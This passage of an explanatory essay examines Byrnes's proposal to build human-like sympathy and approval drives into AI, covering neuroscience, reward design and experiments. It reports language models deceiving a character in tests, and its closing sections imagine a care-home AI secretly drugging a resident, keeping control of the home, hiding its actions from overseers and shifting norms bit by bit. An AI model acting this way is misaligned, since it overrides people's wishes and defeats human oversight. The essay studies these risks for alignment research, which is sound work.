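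Animal experiments suggest a more limited role for oxytocin. Drugs that block it had seemed to prevent prairie voles from bonding with a mate, but in 2023 Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues found that voles born without the usual oxytocin receptor still formed bonds and raised young. These voles may have developed some way to compensate. According to Jamieson and Kohl, mice without oxytocin or its receptor are slow to begin caring for pups, but then care for them almost normally. Liu and colleagues increased the reunion effect by activating oxytocin neurons during isolation.

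These results suggest that oxytocin adjusts several social circuits and often helps to start behaviour. Because it doesn't correspond to one drive, a programmer couldn't copy it as a single "kindness" variable and would have to specify which cells respond to it, under what conditions and with what effect.

### Maps of the brain's wiring

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a brain or brain region and the connections between them. Researchers usually make one by slicing preserved tissue extremely thinly, photographing it with electron microscopes and using software to follow each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. The sizes below are approximate:

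| Tissue | Year | Cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, nearly all of the nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | Several thousand |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,000 neurons | 50 million |
| Human cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2024 | 57,000 cells of all kinds | 150 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | 2025 | 200,000 cells of all kinds | 520 million |
| Mouse, whole brain | Not yet mapped | 70 million neurons | Unknown |
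| Human, whole brain | Not yet mapped | 86 billion neurons | Unknown |

The mouse cortex map came out of a US government programme that cost about 100 million dollars. A large part of the expense is correction work, which took an estimated 33 person-years for the fly brain. At the same rate per neuron, a mouse brain would need more than 16,000 person-years, and mouse neurons are larger and more complicated.

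A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a whole mouse connectome would cost roughly 7 to 22 billion dollars with the methods of the time. That year the US National Institutes of Health announced 150 million dollars of grants to develop better methods. One of the projects, led by Harvard and Google, has about 33 million dollars to map 10 cubic millimetres around the mouse hippocampus, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. E11 Bio, a non-profit, is trying to give each neuron a molecular barcode so that software can recognise it in every slice. It hopes to cut the cost of mapping a mouse brain to about 100 million dollars.

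A map of a whole human brain is much further off. Mapping one cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data, and a brain is more than a million times as large. Even at one dollar per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost 86 billion dollars.

But a project to copy social drives wouldn't need a map of the whole brain. The hypothalamus makes up only a few per cent of a mouse's brain, so mapping it would be roughly as big a job as the hippocampus project. A partial map would cut off many long connections, though, so it could show that a preoptic neuron receives a signal from outside the hypothalamus without showing which cell sent it. Mapping the human hypothalamus would also be a much bigger job, because it has at least about twice the volume of an entire mouse brain.

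### Why Byrnes favours wiring maps

Byrnes argues that connectomes will help explain innate drives more than learning. If the cortex learns from scratch, most of the detail in its wiring reflects what one animal learned. A map of that wiring would be like a list of an AI model's trained weights, which gives only indirect clues to the training method. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, he expects hundreds of small circuits that each do something specific, so a wiring map would come much closer to showing the rules those circuits carry out.

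He also thinks neuroscientists neglect these circuits unless they matter for a well-studied disease, as hunger circuits do for obesity. Cheap maps would cover the neglected circuits too. He would rather understand the drives well before anyone understands the cortex's learning methods, because otherwise people could build powerful brain-like learners without knowing how to make them kind.

Byrnes's distinction is sensible but may be less sharp than he suggests. The US programme behind the mouse cortex map existed partly to find principles that could improve machine learning. It has yet to produce a widely used AI method, which mildly supports Byrnes, though future maps could reveal how connections change during learning. His argument also depends on the contested claim that the cortex starts with little specific content.

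Work on the fruit fly shows that a wiring map can help explain innate behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model from the fly's wiring and estimates of which neurons excite or inhibit others. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts. But the right response to sugar is much the same for every fly, while a social drive may produce different responses to a face depending on whose it is.

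### What a wiring map leaves out

Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still can't fully predict the worm's behaviour from it. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded how other neurons responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells the releasing neuron isn't directly connected to.

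Peptides and hormones are especially important in the hypothalamus. Besides the galanin neurons, Logeman and colleagues studied a neighbouring group that responds to pups in mothers but not in fathers or virgin mice. In mothers, the hormone prolactin leads these neurons to make oxytocin receptors, which they almost completely lack in virgin females. Oxytocin excites the neurons in mothers but has no effect on them in virgins. Even a complete map of the connections between neurons would not show this difference.

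A map can show the size of a connection, which is a reasonable guide to its strength in at least some parts of the brain. It can't directly show how strongly a neuron responds or how readily experience changes the connection, and it doesn't record the circuit's activity. When Logeman and colleagues silenced the neurons in mothers, the mice cared for pups much as before, so other circuits can apparently do the same job. That result would have been hard to predict from a wiring map.

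Some newer methods mark particular proteins in the same tissue as the wiring, which should fill part of the gap. Byrnes says this information would make the maps more useful. He most wants maps of human brains, because he worries that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. He accepts that researchers would still have to interpret the maps and test their ideas with experiments. Those experiments are much harder to do in people than in mice.

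### The distance to a specification

Compassion, approval and fairness all lag behind loneliness and parental care:

| Drive and species | Known | Partly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion, mouse | Mice groom companions in distress | Some pathways between hypothalamus, amygdala and dopamine neurons | Whether mice care how the other animal feels, and any friend–enemy signal |
| Compassion, human | Concern varies with who is suffering | Areas of cortex that respond to others' pain | The innate cells, the computation and the source of reward |
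| Approval, mouse | Contact with companions can be rewarding | How touch reaches dopamine neurons | Whether mice want approval at all |
| Approval, human | Praise engages the general reward system | How being watched changes behaviour | Whether the reward is innate, and which cells produce it |
| Fairness, mouse | No circuit specific to fairness | How mice respond to missing an expected reward | Whether mice object to unequal shares |
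| Fairness, human | People reject some unfair offers, and standards vary by society | Areas of cortex involved in judging and refusing offers | Whether a separate innate drive exists |

Mice are therefore most useful for studying compassion. They may be of little use for studying approval as Byrnes describes it, because it depends on imagining what an absent person thinks. Researchers may need to study monkeys and human patients instead, but the methods that worked in mice are much harder to use on either.

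Published estimates of the time still needed are vague, and most are for mapping brains. In 2023 Byrnes wrote that it was "not crazy to hope for" a whole primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s, if everything went well. He meant only that this was possible. A software engineer in the Princeton laboratory that led the fly project replied that a mouse brain might take roughly a decade, somewhat optimistically, and a primate brain a few decades. Marblestone estimates that testing Byrnes's theory will take "more than a few years", and in Asterisk he compares testing it without a unified brain map to a fishing expedition.

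Parental care offers a rough comparison. In 1974 Michael Numan reported that damage to the preoptic area stopped mother rats from looking after their pups. Dulac's laboratory identified the galanin neurons 40 years later, and in 2026 what makes pups rewarding was still an open question. Research is faster now. One paper on loneliness identified two cell groups, traced their connections and found the main sense involved. But even that paper didn't produce a rule that a programmer could copy with confidence, though it studied a fairly simple drive in an animal on which researchers can run almost any experiment.

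## Building the drives into an artificial learner

Even with a complete description of a human social drive, engineers would have to build substitutes for the parts of a person it relies on. The compassion circuit, for example, depends on a body that feels pleasure and pain and on a brainstem that reacts to faces and voices. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes lists three things engineers would need: emotion concepts that the reward function can read, a way to make the machine use those concepts when it thinks about people, and a rule that turns the result into reward. He has options for each but no finished design.

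### Emotion concepts the reward function can read

A brain-like learner that watches enough people will form some concept of being pleased, because the concept helps it predict what they do next. Its engineers then face the grounding problem, since the reward function can't respond to the concept until something labels it.

Engineers could imitate the brain by giving the machine its own emotions, letting it form concepts of them, and training predictors to link each concept to the internal signal behind it. Or they could use interpretability, the study of what the patterns inside a trained AI represent. After the machine had watched many videos of people, engineers would find the pattern for "this person is pleased" and connect it to the reward function. They could also write the emotion concepts by hand before the machine learned anything, which is roughly what many evolutionary psychologists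 think genes do.

Byrnes suspects that writing the concepts by hand doesn't make sense. Listing the emotions is easy, but it is hard to connect embarrassment to a blush, a dropped tray or the silence after a bad joke, and the machine would have to learn those connections anyway. He currently leans towards interpretability instead.

Byrnes's main worry about this approach is what he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". The machine goes on learning after the engineers have labelled its concepts, so they must decide whether to keep correcting the labels. If they do, the machine will eventually reach situations where the corrections are wrong. For example, a program that labels smiling people as pleased would fail once the machine could invent a drug that made miserable people smile. If the engineers stop correcting the labels, the machine's concepts will keep changing, and a pattern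 that once stood for pleasure may come to stand for something else. Byrnes finds both results intuitively unacceptable but points out that people face the same dilemma. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating, as people do.

All three options would also work better with a detailed model of human emotions and moods, which nobody has. Byrnes thinks a complete human connectome and a lot of interpretation might produce one. He doesn't know whether the existing fragments are enough.

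### Making the machine think about people's feelings

An AI could know exactly what pleases Anna and still think of her only as the person with the password. Byrnes sees no plausible way to make it consider her feelings except to copy how the brain does it. Detectors would respond to a person's presence by briefly directing the AI's attention to what that person feels. He would also make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding. That should help with one of sympathy's weaknesses, since an AI that enjoyed thinking about people would have less reason to escape their suffering by ignoring them.

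The detectors are probably the easiest component to build, because ordinary machine learning can already recognise human faces and speech. Engineers could also make them more selective than the human versions, which seem to respond to appealing animals too. Byrnes leans towards making them respond only to people. The machine would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to, and he thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them.

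It is less clear how to make the machine consider people it never sees or hears. A program that manages a water supply, for example, affects thousands of people but receives only their meter readings. In Byrnes's theory of the brain, short-term predictors extend the reaction from seeing a face to merely thinking of a person, so the machine would need predictors that extended it equally well to a column of numbers.

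### Turning the reading into reward

The simplified rule for the compassion circuit multiplies arousal, the friend–enemy parameter and the other person's apparent pleasure. A programmer could write that in one line, but giving the machine the right experiences is harder.

Byrnes suggests having the learner watch a lot of YouTube, which could teach it sympathy for the people on screen. Videos can't teach it to want approval, because nobody in a recording is thinking about the learner. For that, it would have to interact with live people who react to what it does, and Byrnes can't think of an alternative. In his example, someone asks the learner to solve a problem and says "great!" when it does.

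A machine has no pulse to quicken, so programmers would also need a substitute for arousal. This gives them an unusual kind of control. Byrnes points out that a program that recognises particular people on video could determine whose approval the machine wants, whereas parents have to watch their teenagers choose their own idols. Suppose the program sets arousal at 0.9 for Hugh and 0.1 for a stranger, the friend–enemy value is 0.5 for both, and both look equally delighted with the machine, at 0.8:

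Hugh: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

stranger: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04

Hugh's approval counts nine times as much, so whoever controls this setting has great influence over what the machine will value.

Nobody knows how strong to make sympathy and approval relative to each other or to the machine's other rewards. Byrnes hopes personality research will help, because he thinks people differ partly in the strength of their innate drives. If he could explain how those differences produce a scrupulous adult or a ruthless one, designers would have a rough guide to how strong to make each drive.

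### Drives to leave out

Byrnes would copy only sympathy and approval reward. He thinks the wish to be feared, loneliness, play, lust and the various moods are basically useless for alignment. He also leaves out love, because he thinks it relies on much the same engineering principles as the two drives he keeps.

To remove spite and schadenfreude, he would keep the friend–enemy parameter always positive. In the earlier example, the student's alarming enemy had a value of −0.5, and his misery gave her a reward of +0.27. If the parameter can't fall below 0.1, the result becomes 0.9 × 0.1 × (−0.6), or about −0.05, so his misery bothers her slightly. Byrnes now suspects that the friendly and hostile rewards come from different groups of cells in the hypothalamus, while sympathy and approval share a circuit. If so, a designer could copy the friendly circuit without the hostile one.

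Byrnes thinks a machine without spite need not be a pushover, because it could oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims and plan how to do it.

He is more worried that a machine may be unable to read an emotion it lacks. In his theory, the student recognises Anna's pleasure by activating a concept formed from the student's own pleasure. A machine that had never felt contempt would have no such concept of contempt. It could still learn from books that contemptuous people sneer, and predict what they would do, but its reward function would have no signal for contempt. Someone's contempt for the machine's conduct might then not make it ashamed, so removing a hostile emotion could weaken approval reward too.

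Byrnes suggests that designers might include such emotions at very low strength, perhaps only during training. They would then have to make sure that the machine kept the concept but not any habits it had learned from the feeling. Engineers could avoid this problem by using interpretability to find and label the machine's concept of other people's contempt directly, but the updating dilemma would then apply to that label as well.

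### Two routes to pride in honesty

A designer who wants an honest machine has to influence which traits it takes pride in. Both ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur apply here, and Byrnes regards them as ends of a spectrum.

On the *person-first* route, the machine comes to admire someone who values honesty, such as Hugh. The designers can choose Hugh, but they can't easily control which of his reactions the machine learns from. Sometimes an honest answer will please Hugh, and sometimes a flattering one will. He expresses approval in both cases, so Byrnes expects the machine to learn to get approval by whatever means work, including lies. Byrnes also thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the machine comes across.

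Designers might try to let the machine win approval honestly and then stop updating its likes and dislikes before it discovers flattery. Byrnes doubts that sincere honesty would develop before flattery.

This seems to conflict with his story about Alex, who rejects a dishonest trick because he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The two accounts are compatible if Alex already believes that honesty is what Hugh cares about. An admirer who had learned only which answers made Hugh smile might imagine him smiling at the result of the trick.

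The *desire-first* route starts with something the machine enjoys for reasons unrelated to people. Designers would make confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. This alone wouldn't make the machine honest, since a liar also benefits from understanding the world. But people who explained things clearly would excite the machine, and Byrnes thinks such excitement blends into admiration. The machine would then enjoy imagining those people's approval, and they would approve of someone who worked out the truth and shared it.

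Byrnes also proposes a more direct mechanism. People who love a subject often enjoy telling others about it, as if their listeners were bound to love it too. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, which a very intelligent machine would soon correct. He now leans towards some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts, which need not involve a false belief and so might last. He is still quite uncertain about the details and thinks it is important to settle them.

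Byrnes favours the desire-first route mainly because it doesn't require the machine to distinguish honesty from everything else that earns approval. He also thinks it explains his own scruples about honesty and his urge to share what he has worked out, and he sees a similar temperament in many people who do good work on AI safety. He admits that part of the appeal may be familiarity, and these impressions are thin evidence for a design. Scientists who love their subject sometimes fabricate data, so delight in understanding doesn't reliably lead to honesty even in people.

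He would still expose the machine to approval from real people, because it has to share its insights with someone and because wanting people's approval may bring some respect for democratic fairness along with the temptation to flatter. He calls the arrangement "crazy and convoluted" and says that nobody would propose it without the human example. He wonders whether programmers could also use interpretability to intervene in what the machine takes pride in, but he has no design for this.

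### Whether evolved drives deserve copying

All of this assumes that human drives are worth having. Evolution presumably favoured sympathy and the wish for approval because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which doesn't show that they lead to good moral judgements. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments mean for AI. It gives the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to accept it. If natural selection shaped our values regardless of moral truth, we may also lack a good reason to accept those values.

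An argument that undermined every human value would not help a designer, because it would undermine both the preference for sympathy over spite and any judgement about what to install instead. Dale and Saad point out that the choice of a criterion for good values would be open to the same doubt.

Narrower arguments are more useful because they can count against one drive without affecting another. Dale and Saad review an attempt to debunk the value people place on retribution, which would support Byrnes's decision to leave out spite. They also review an attempt to debunk the belief that humans matter more than other animals, which is a problem for Byrnes because he would tune the machine's sympathy only to people. They imagine, too, that a bias against digital minds might turn out to reflect our ancestors' opportunities for cooperation rather than a moral truth. Choosing whom the detectors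 respond to is therefore partly a moral decision.

Byrnes's basic argument is that if people can reach a good future, human-like machines probably can too. The argument doesn't require the drives to track moral truth, and a debunking argument that defeated it would also count against leaving the future to humans.

A capable machine might also come across these arguments itself, learn that engineers had chosen its drives, and conclude that its concern for people was unjustified. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little in response to such arguments than too much, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when its members largely agreed. If Byrnes is right about drives, though, an argument wouldn't directly switch off the reward, just as people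 who learn why evolution made sugar taste good still enjoy it.

### Simple agents with social rewards

Programmers have already given social rewards to much simpler systems. In 2018 Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind put a version of Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula into the reward function of agents that gathered apples in small computer games. They compared the agents' recent rewards rather than their rewards at each moment, because otherwise every apple would have briefly put the agent that picked it ahead. In one game, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a river. Agents whose reward fell when they had more than others learned to do their share of the cleaning. In another game, apples stopped growing back if the agents picked too many, and agents whose reward fell when they had less than others helped by penalising those that overpicked.

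These agents cooperated better, but partly through resentment, which a designer might want to leave out. They were also very different from the human circuit, because their reward depended on comparing earnings. They had no need to recognise feelings, since the program gave each agent the others' reward values.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) removes that information. During training, each agent can see what the others observe and do, but it knows only its own reward. It learns a model of what it finds rewarding and uses it to estimate the others' rewards. This is closer to Byrnes's theory, in which people read others through concepts they learned from themselves. It also has the same weakness as a machine with missing emotions, because when two agents have different reward functions, the estimate shows only what the first would feel in the second's place. For example, a machine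 that enjoyed only solving puzzles might estimate that a hungry person would get no reward from food.

Designers will also need to check whether a machine that shares its food does so out of concern for others. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) infer motives from behaviour. They model each agent as weighing its own welfare against that of others, and they find that observing an agent in different groups reliably separates its altruism from its other preferences. They can then generate behaviour with more or less altruism. This method could help a designer measure the strength of a drive, but it does not explain how a brain would produce one.

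Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave agents something like hunger. Their simplest experiment imitates a study of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent controls the food and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner. An agent that gets no food has a one in ten chance of becoming hungry, and the run ends if either stays hungry for ten steps. The agent's reward depends on how much its total need falls:

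total need = own need + w × partner's need

Being fed counts as a need of about 0.05 and being hungry as about 3. The weight w is 0 for an agent concerned only with itself and 0.5 for one whose need is coupled to its partner's. If the agent is fed and its partner is hungry, its expected need after one step is:

| | Eats | Passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled, w = 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Coupled, w = 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

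Coupling changes an agent's best strategy from eating to sharing. In training, uncoupled agents rarely shared, even when they could see that their partner was hungry. Coupled agents that couldn't see their partner's state passed food very often, to be safe, while those that could see it were better at giving food when the partner needed it. In a two-dimensional world, coupled agents also learned to carry food to a partner that had become too weak to move.

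This supports Byrnes's view that knowing about someone's need doesn't by itself create a wish to help. But it is only weak evidence against Sotala's view, because these agents received the information directly and never had to simulate a partner to predict it.

In another experiment, Yoshida and Man made the partner's need visible only through an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed program computed from its energy. The agent learned to decode its own expressions, for which it knew the right answers, and then applied the decoder to its partner's. They tested this in a small grid where the agent had to carry food from one end to the other. On average, both agents stayed alive for this many steps:

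| What the agent had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and sight of the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Byrnes proposes that the brain takes what a person learns about themselves and applies it to others, and this step worked here. But even when the decoder was random, coupled agents kept their partners alive much longer than uncoupled ones did. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and can't yet explain it. Helpful behaviour therefore doesn't prove that an agent has read its partner correctly.

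Yoshida and Man's agents also had a large advantage over any machine that has to read people, because both agents used the same program to turn energy into expressions. A machine has no human face or body to practise on. The agents had one need and a fixed concern for one partner, with nothing corresponding to friends, enemies, arousal or approval.

### Self-other overlap in language models

Another approach changes how an AI represents itself and other people, without adding a social reward. The software company AE Studio calls this *self-other overlap*. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried it on three language models with 7, 27 and 78 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They gave each model pairs of prompts that were nearly identical, except that one concerned the model recommending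 a room to itself and the other concerned it recommending a room to a man called Bob. They then adjusted the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two prompts:

D = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is one unit's activity on the prompt about the model itself, and bᵢ is the same unit's activity on the prompt about Bob.

In the main test, the model and Bob both want to steal a valuable object, and Bob asks which room it is in. The researchers counted it as deception if the model sent him to the room with the cheap object. They also tried a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which the models had deceived Bob about 99 to 100 per cent of the time before the adjustment. The rates of deception were:

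| Model size | Main test, before | Main test, after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest had made almost no difference. The adjustment slightly lowered the two larger models' scores on a general test of ability. All three models could still usually say where Bob believed an object was, so they had not simply confused Bob with themselves. Carauleanu and colleagues also report less deception by simple agents in a game where one could lure the other into a trap.

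The drop in deception is large, but these tests don't measure concern for Bob. A model that had learned to answer Bob as it would answer itself would name the right room whether or not it cared what happened to him. Whether greater overlap caused the change is also uncertain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but the first measure of overlap across the layers showed no improvement. The researchers then looked at a different set of layers and found an improvement there.

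Byrnes had criticised the general idea before these results appeared. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he argues against both Carauleanu and Millidge that learning would soon remove any motive to care that came from the overlap, in his estimate within five minutes. He accepts that the shared meaning lasts, since "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy" activate some of the same neurons, and he thinks evolved social drives may use it.

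The language-model experiment doesn't answer this objection, because a brain-like learner would never stop learning, and the researchers tested the models without continuing to train them on the consequences of their choices. To test Byrnes's claim, researchers could reward the adjusted models whenever they kept the valuable object for themselves, and measure how soon the models began deceiving Bob again.

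## How copied drives could fail in a more capable mind

Suppose a machine built with sympathy and approval reward, but no spite, runs a care home. One of the residents, Ruth, has arthritis but refuses anything stronger than mild painkillers because she wants a clear head to finish her memoirs. The machine respects this. Over the next ten years it becomes far more capable than any nurse and comes to control the medicines, the records and eventually much of the world outside. Byrnes's evidence that these drives can make someone kind comes from people, who have never had such abilities, so it is uncertain whether the machine would keep treating Ruth well.

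### Pleasure against people's wishes

Sympathy reward depends on how Ruth seems to feel. A machine with that drive alone would try to give her as much pleasure as possible, and her wishes would matter only through their effect on her mood. If a drug could keep her blissful all day, the machine would have a reason to slip it into her tea. It would also have a reason to keep control of the home, because a new manager might stop the drug. Keeping control is an example of what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different long-term goals to make the same things useful, such as power and staying switched on.

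In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects sympathy alone to produce a ruthless machine that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips. The machine might instead kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He says there are worse futures, but he wants people who like ordinary life to be able to keep it.

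Approval reward should push the other way, because Ruth would be appalled to learn about the drug, and a machine that wants her good opinion would find her disapproval unpleasant to imagine. Byrnes expects such reactions to grow into pride in respecting other people's preferences. He finds the effects of approval harder to predict than those of sympathy, and the effects of both together harder still.

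Much depends on how strong the two drives are. Let the strength of approval be 1 and the strength of sympathy be s. With invented numbers, an ordinary sedative would lift Ruth's mood by 0.3, and the machine imagines disapproval of 0.6 if it gave her one secretly. It refuses as long as 0.3 × s is less than 0.6, so any s below 2 will do. Then it invents a drug that would lift her mood by 1.1. Now it refuses only if

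1.1 × s < 0.6, or s < 0.55

Sympathy can also be too weak. Suppose that adjusting Ruth's heating at three in the morning improves her mood by 0.3, takes effort that the machine counts as a loss of 0.1, and impresses nobody. The machine will make the adjustment only if s is above 0.33. The acceptable range for s was 0.33 to 2 before the new drug and is 0.33 to 0.55 after it.

Byrnes discusses this problem, and several others, through a dialogue between an imagined pessimist and optimist. The optimist points out that unlimited sympathy would override every other motive and that almost none would have no effect, so some strength in between should influence behavior without dominating it. The pessimist replies that this argument isn't conclusive and doesn't help anyone find the right strength. As Ruth's case illustrates, the range of workable strengths can also shrink as the machine's abilities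 grow, so a machine could pass every test now and fail after its next discovery.

The optimist adds that normal people don't force others into "experience machines", imaginary devices that supply endless pleasant experiences. But nobody has ever had one, and the pessimist suspects that humanity will eventually drift towards something similar.

### Errors in the moral circle

A moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare someone cares about. The machine's moral circle could leave out people or include things that have no feelings.

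Tom, another resident, has Parkinson's disease, which has stiffened his face and flattened his voice. If the machine's detectors rely on lively faces and voices, it may hardly react to him. Byrnes compares this kind of mistake to most people's indifference to bacteria. Down the corridor, a woman with dementia cuddles a doll that cries like a baby, and the machine might send a nurse to the doll instead of to Tom. Byrnes's example of this second kind of mistake is an AI that spends resources on teddy bears instead of people.

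Engineers could test for both mistakes by showing the machine many stiff faces, dolls and photographs. But even in people, detectors alone don't determine what someone cares about. They reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but individuals and cultures differ over cases in between, such as flies. Someone who regards bees as little automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends care.

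Byrnes also speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until a gradual cultural change between about 1300 and 800 BC. This would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, the same innate detectors can produce very different moral circles.

Motives can also distort the machine's sense of who counts as a person. *Social drives 1* describes how people escape the discomfort of sympathy by ceasing to see a sufferer as a person. Tom's misery lowers the machine's reward every day, and the easiest remedy might be to think of him as a set of medical readings. Byrnes would make paying attention to people rewarding, which should help Tom, but this would also make the doll more attractive if it set off the detectors too.

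A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a 2025 post by Byrnes, thinks much of the widening of human concern came from culture. For most of history, people who saw slaves suffer every day had no moral objection to slavery. Today few people object to the suffering of farm animals. Human drives have presumably changed little over that time, so copying them wouldn't by itself give a machine the moral circle its designers want. The machine's moral circle would also depend on what it read and whom it learned from.

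### Whether care depends on similarity

Most people care more about other people than about apes, more about apes than about pigs, and not at all about microbes. Perhaps the innate rule is to be kinder to others the more they resemble us. A machine with a copy of that rule would feel closest to other machines, such as the program that runs the pharmacy, and might care about Ruth roughly as much as most people care about a pig.

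Byrnes doubts that kindness depends on similarity. Dogs can be kind to people and to goats. People are fond of elephants, he thinks more because of their faces and the way they move than because of any resemblance to humans. On his account, the detectors respond to particular cues, and a programmer could choose different ones. He thinks it would be straightforward to build a machine that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he says he would care about the suffering of faceless aliens who communicated by gurgling.

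A study described by USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, offers a little experimental support for this. People came to care more about someone whose happiness they had learned to associate with a reward for themselves. They didn't need to share that person's experiences or values, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. But everyone in the study was human, so it doesn't show what would happen between a person and something as different as a machine.

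The objection is more serious if Millidge is right that empathy arises because a brain uses the same concepts for itself and for others, a view Byrnes disputes in *Against empathy-by-default*. A machine without joints would have few concepts in common with someone who has arthritis. Byrnes's theory doesn't entirely avoid the problem, since his circuit may also misread feelings the machine has never had. So the machine might care about Ruth and still misjudge what she needs.

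Approval has a similar problem. A commenter on *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* asked what would happen if an AI wanted the approval of other AIs instead of people's. If thousands of copies of Ruth's machine ran thousands of care homes, they might talk to one another far more than to any resident. Engineers could program the machine to want only human approval, as Byrnes suggests, but its learned pride might still come to depend on the other copies' standards.

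### Approval and unequal power

Suppose a machine has access to a medicine cabinet that a nurse checks every night. Ten years later, the machine keeps the records and runs the cameras, so it could hide anything it did. If it had behaved well only because it might be caught, nothing would restrain it anymore.

Byrnes wavered for months over how seriously to take this danger. His pessimist thinks approval reward can produce some cooperation among people of similar power, because they can catch and shame one another. Even the shame that keeps Byrnes from lying starts with the thought of being caught. A far more capable machine could make plans in which being caught was as inconceivable as a "static spinning spherical octagon". It could also obtain approval by force, brainwashing people into adoring it and then altering their brains to feel more adoration than any human can today.

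The optimist replies that pride is different from fear of discovery. Byrnes's reluctance to tell even lies that would upset nobody suggests this. A machine that feared only discovery would be very dangerous, because it would wait to misbehave until it had a really good plan for avoiding detection.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a hypothetical in which an all-powerful being called Omega offers to get Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea if Byrnes lets it vaporise a distant planet of billions of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but Byrnes would still refuse, because the thought of what happens to the aliens is as unpleasant to him as stubbing a toe. An AI whose reward depended only on its outward behaviour would have no such reason to refuse. It would learn from small, undetected offences that breaking rules can bring more reward.

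This is good evidence that people's thoughts can restrain them when nobody is watching. But the motive in the example is sympathy, which is the drive that favours the secret drug in Ruth's case. In the machine, approval reward would have to last just as well without an audience.

The pessimist thinks imagined approval may work only for a while. People start to behave irrationally or badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others, so pride may need occasional reminders from real life. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed pretty sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, and critics whom Lee's government detained without trial might describe him differently. The optimist also suggests that if people need these reminders, researchers could look for the mechanism responsible and adjust it in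 the machine.

In the proposed compassion circuit, arousal depends on how much an encounter seems to matter to the machine, so a machine that needed nobody might feel almost nothing for the person it meets. Engineers could avoid this by making arousal depend on who is present rather than on what the machine stands to gain or lose.

Another commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* suggested that people who make the world better may do so partly because their intelligence is limited. Engineers could limit a machine too, but someone else would copy the design and remove the limit. Byrnes replied that he is interested in what people sometimes do, even if rarely. He thinks a few people act on their principles when they are confident that nobody will find out, or even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it. If so, a brain can produce such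 a motive, and researchers can try to learn how. He concludes that some motives of this kind would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a machine whose pride had developed in the right way.

### Slow changes in what people accept

Suppose the engineers chose a sympathy strength of 0.5, which is within the acceptable range. The new drug is then worth 0.55 to the machine, and the disapproval it imagines counts 0.6 against that, so it leaves Ruth alone. But it could offer everyone a tenth of the dose at the Christmas party. That would be worth about 0.055, and the staff might mind so little that the imagined disapproval counted only 0.02. The next year it offers the drug on birthdays as well, and later on Sunday evenings. After ten such steps, most residents take the full dose every day and think anyone who refuses is odd, and Ruth may have come to agree.

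AI researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. When a rule blocks the best route to a goal, a system tends to find the closest route that the rule still allows. Byrnes's pessimist worries that sympathy will eventually override the desire for approval this way, because sympathy's goal stays fixed while approval depends on the opinions of people the machine can influence. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* concedes that its case for ethical restraints doesn't remove this problem for AIs with long-term goals. It also suggests that less human-like motives would make such problems harder, which modestly favours copying human ones.

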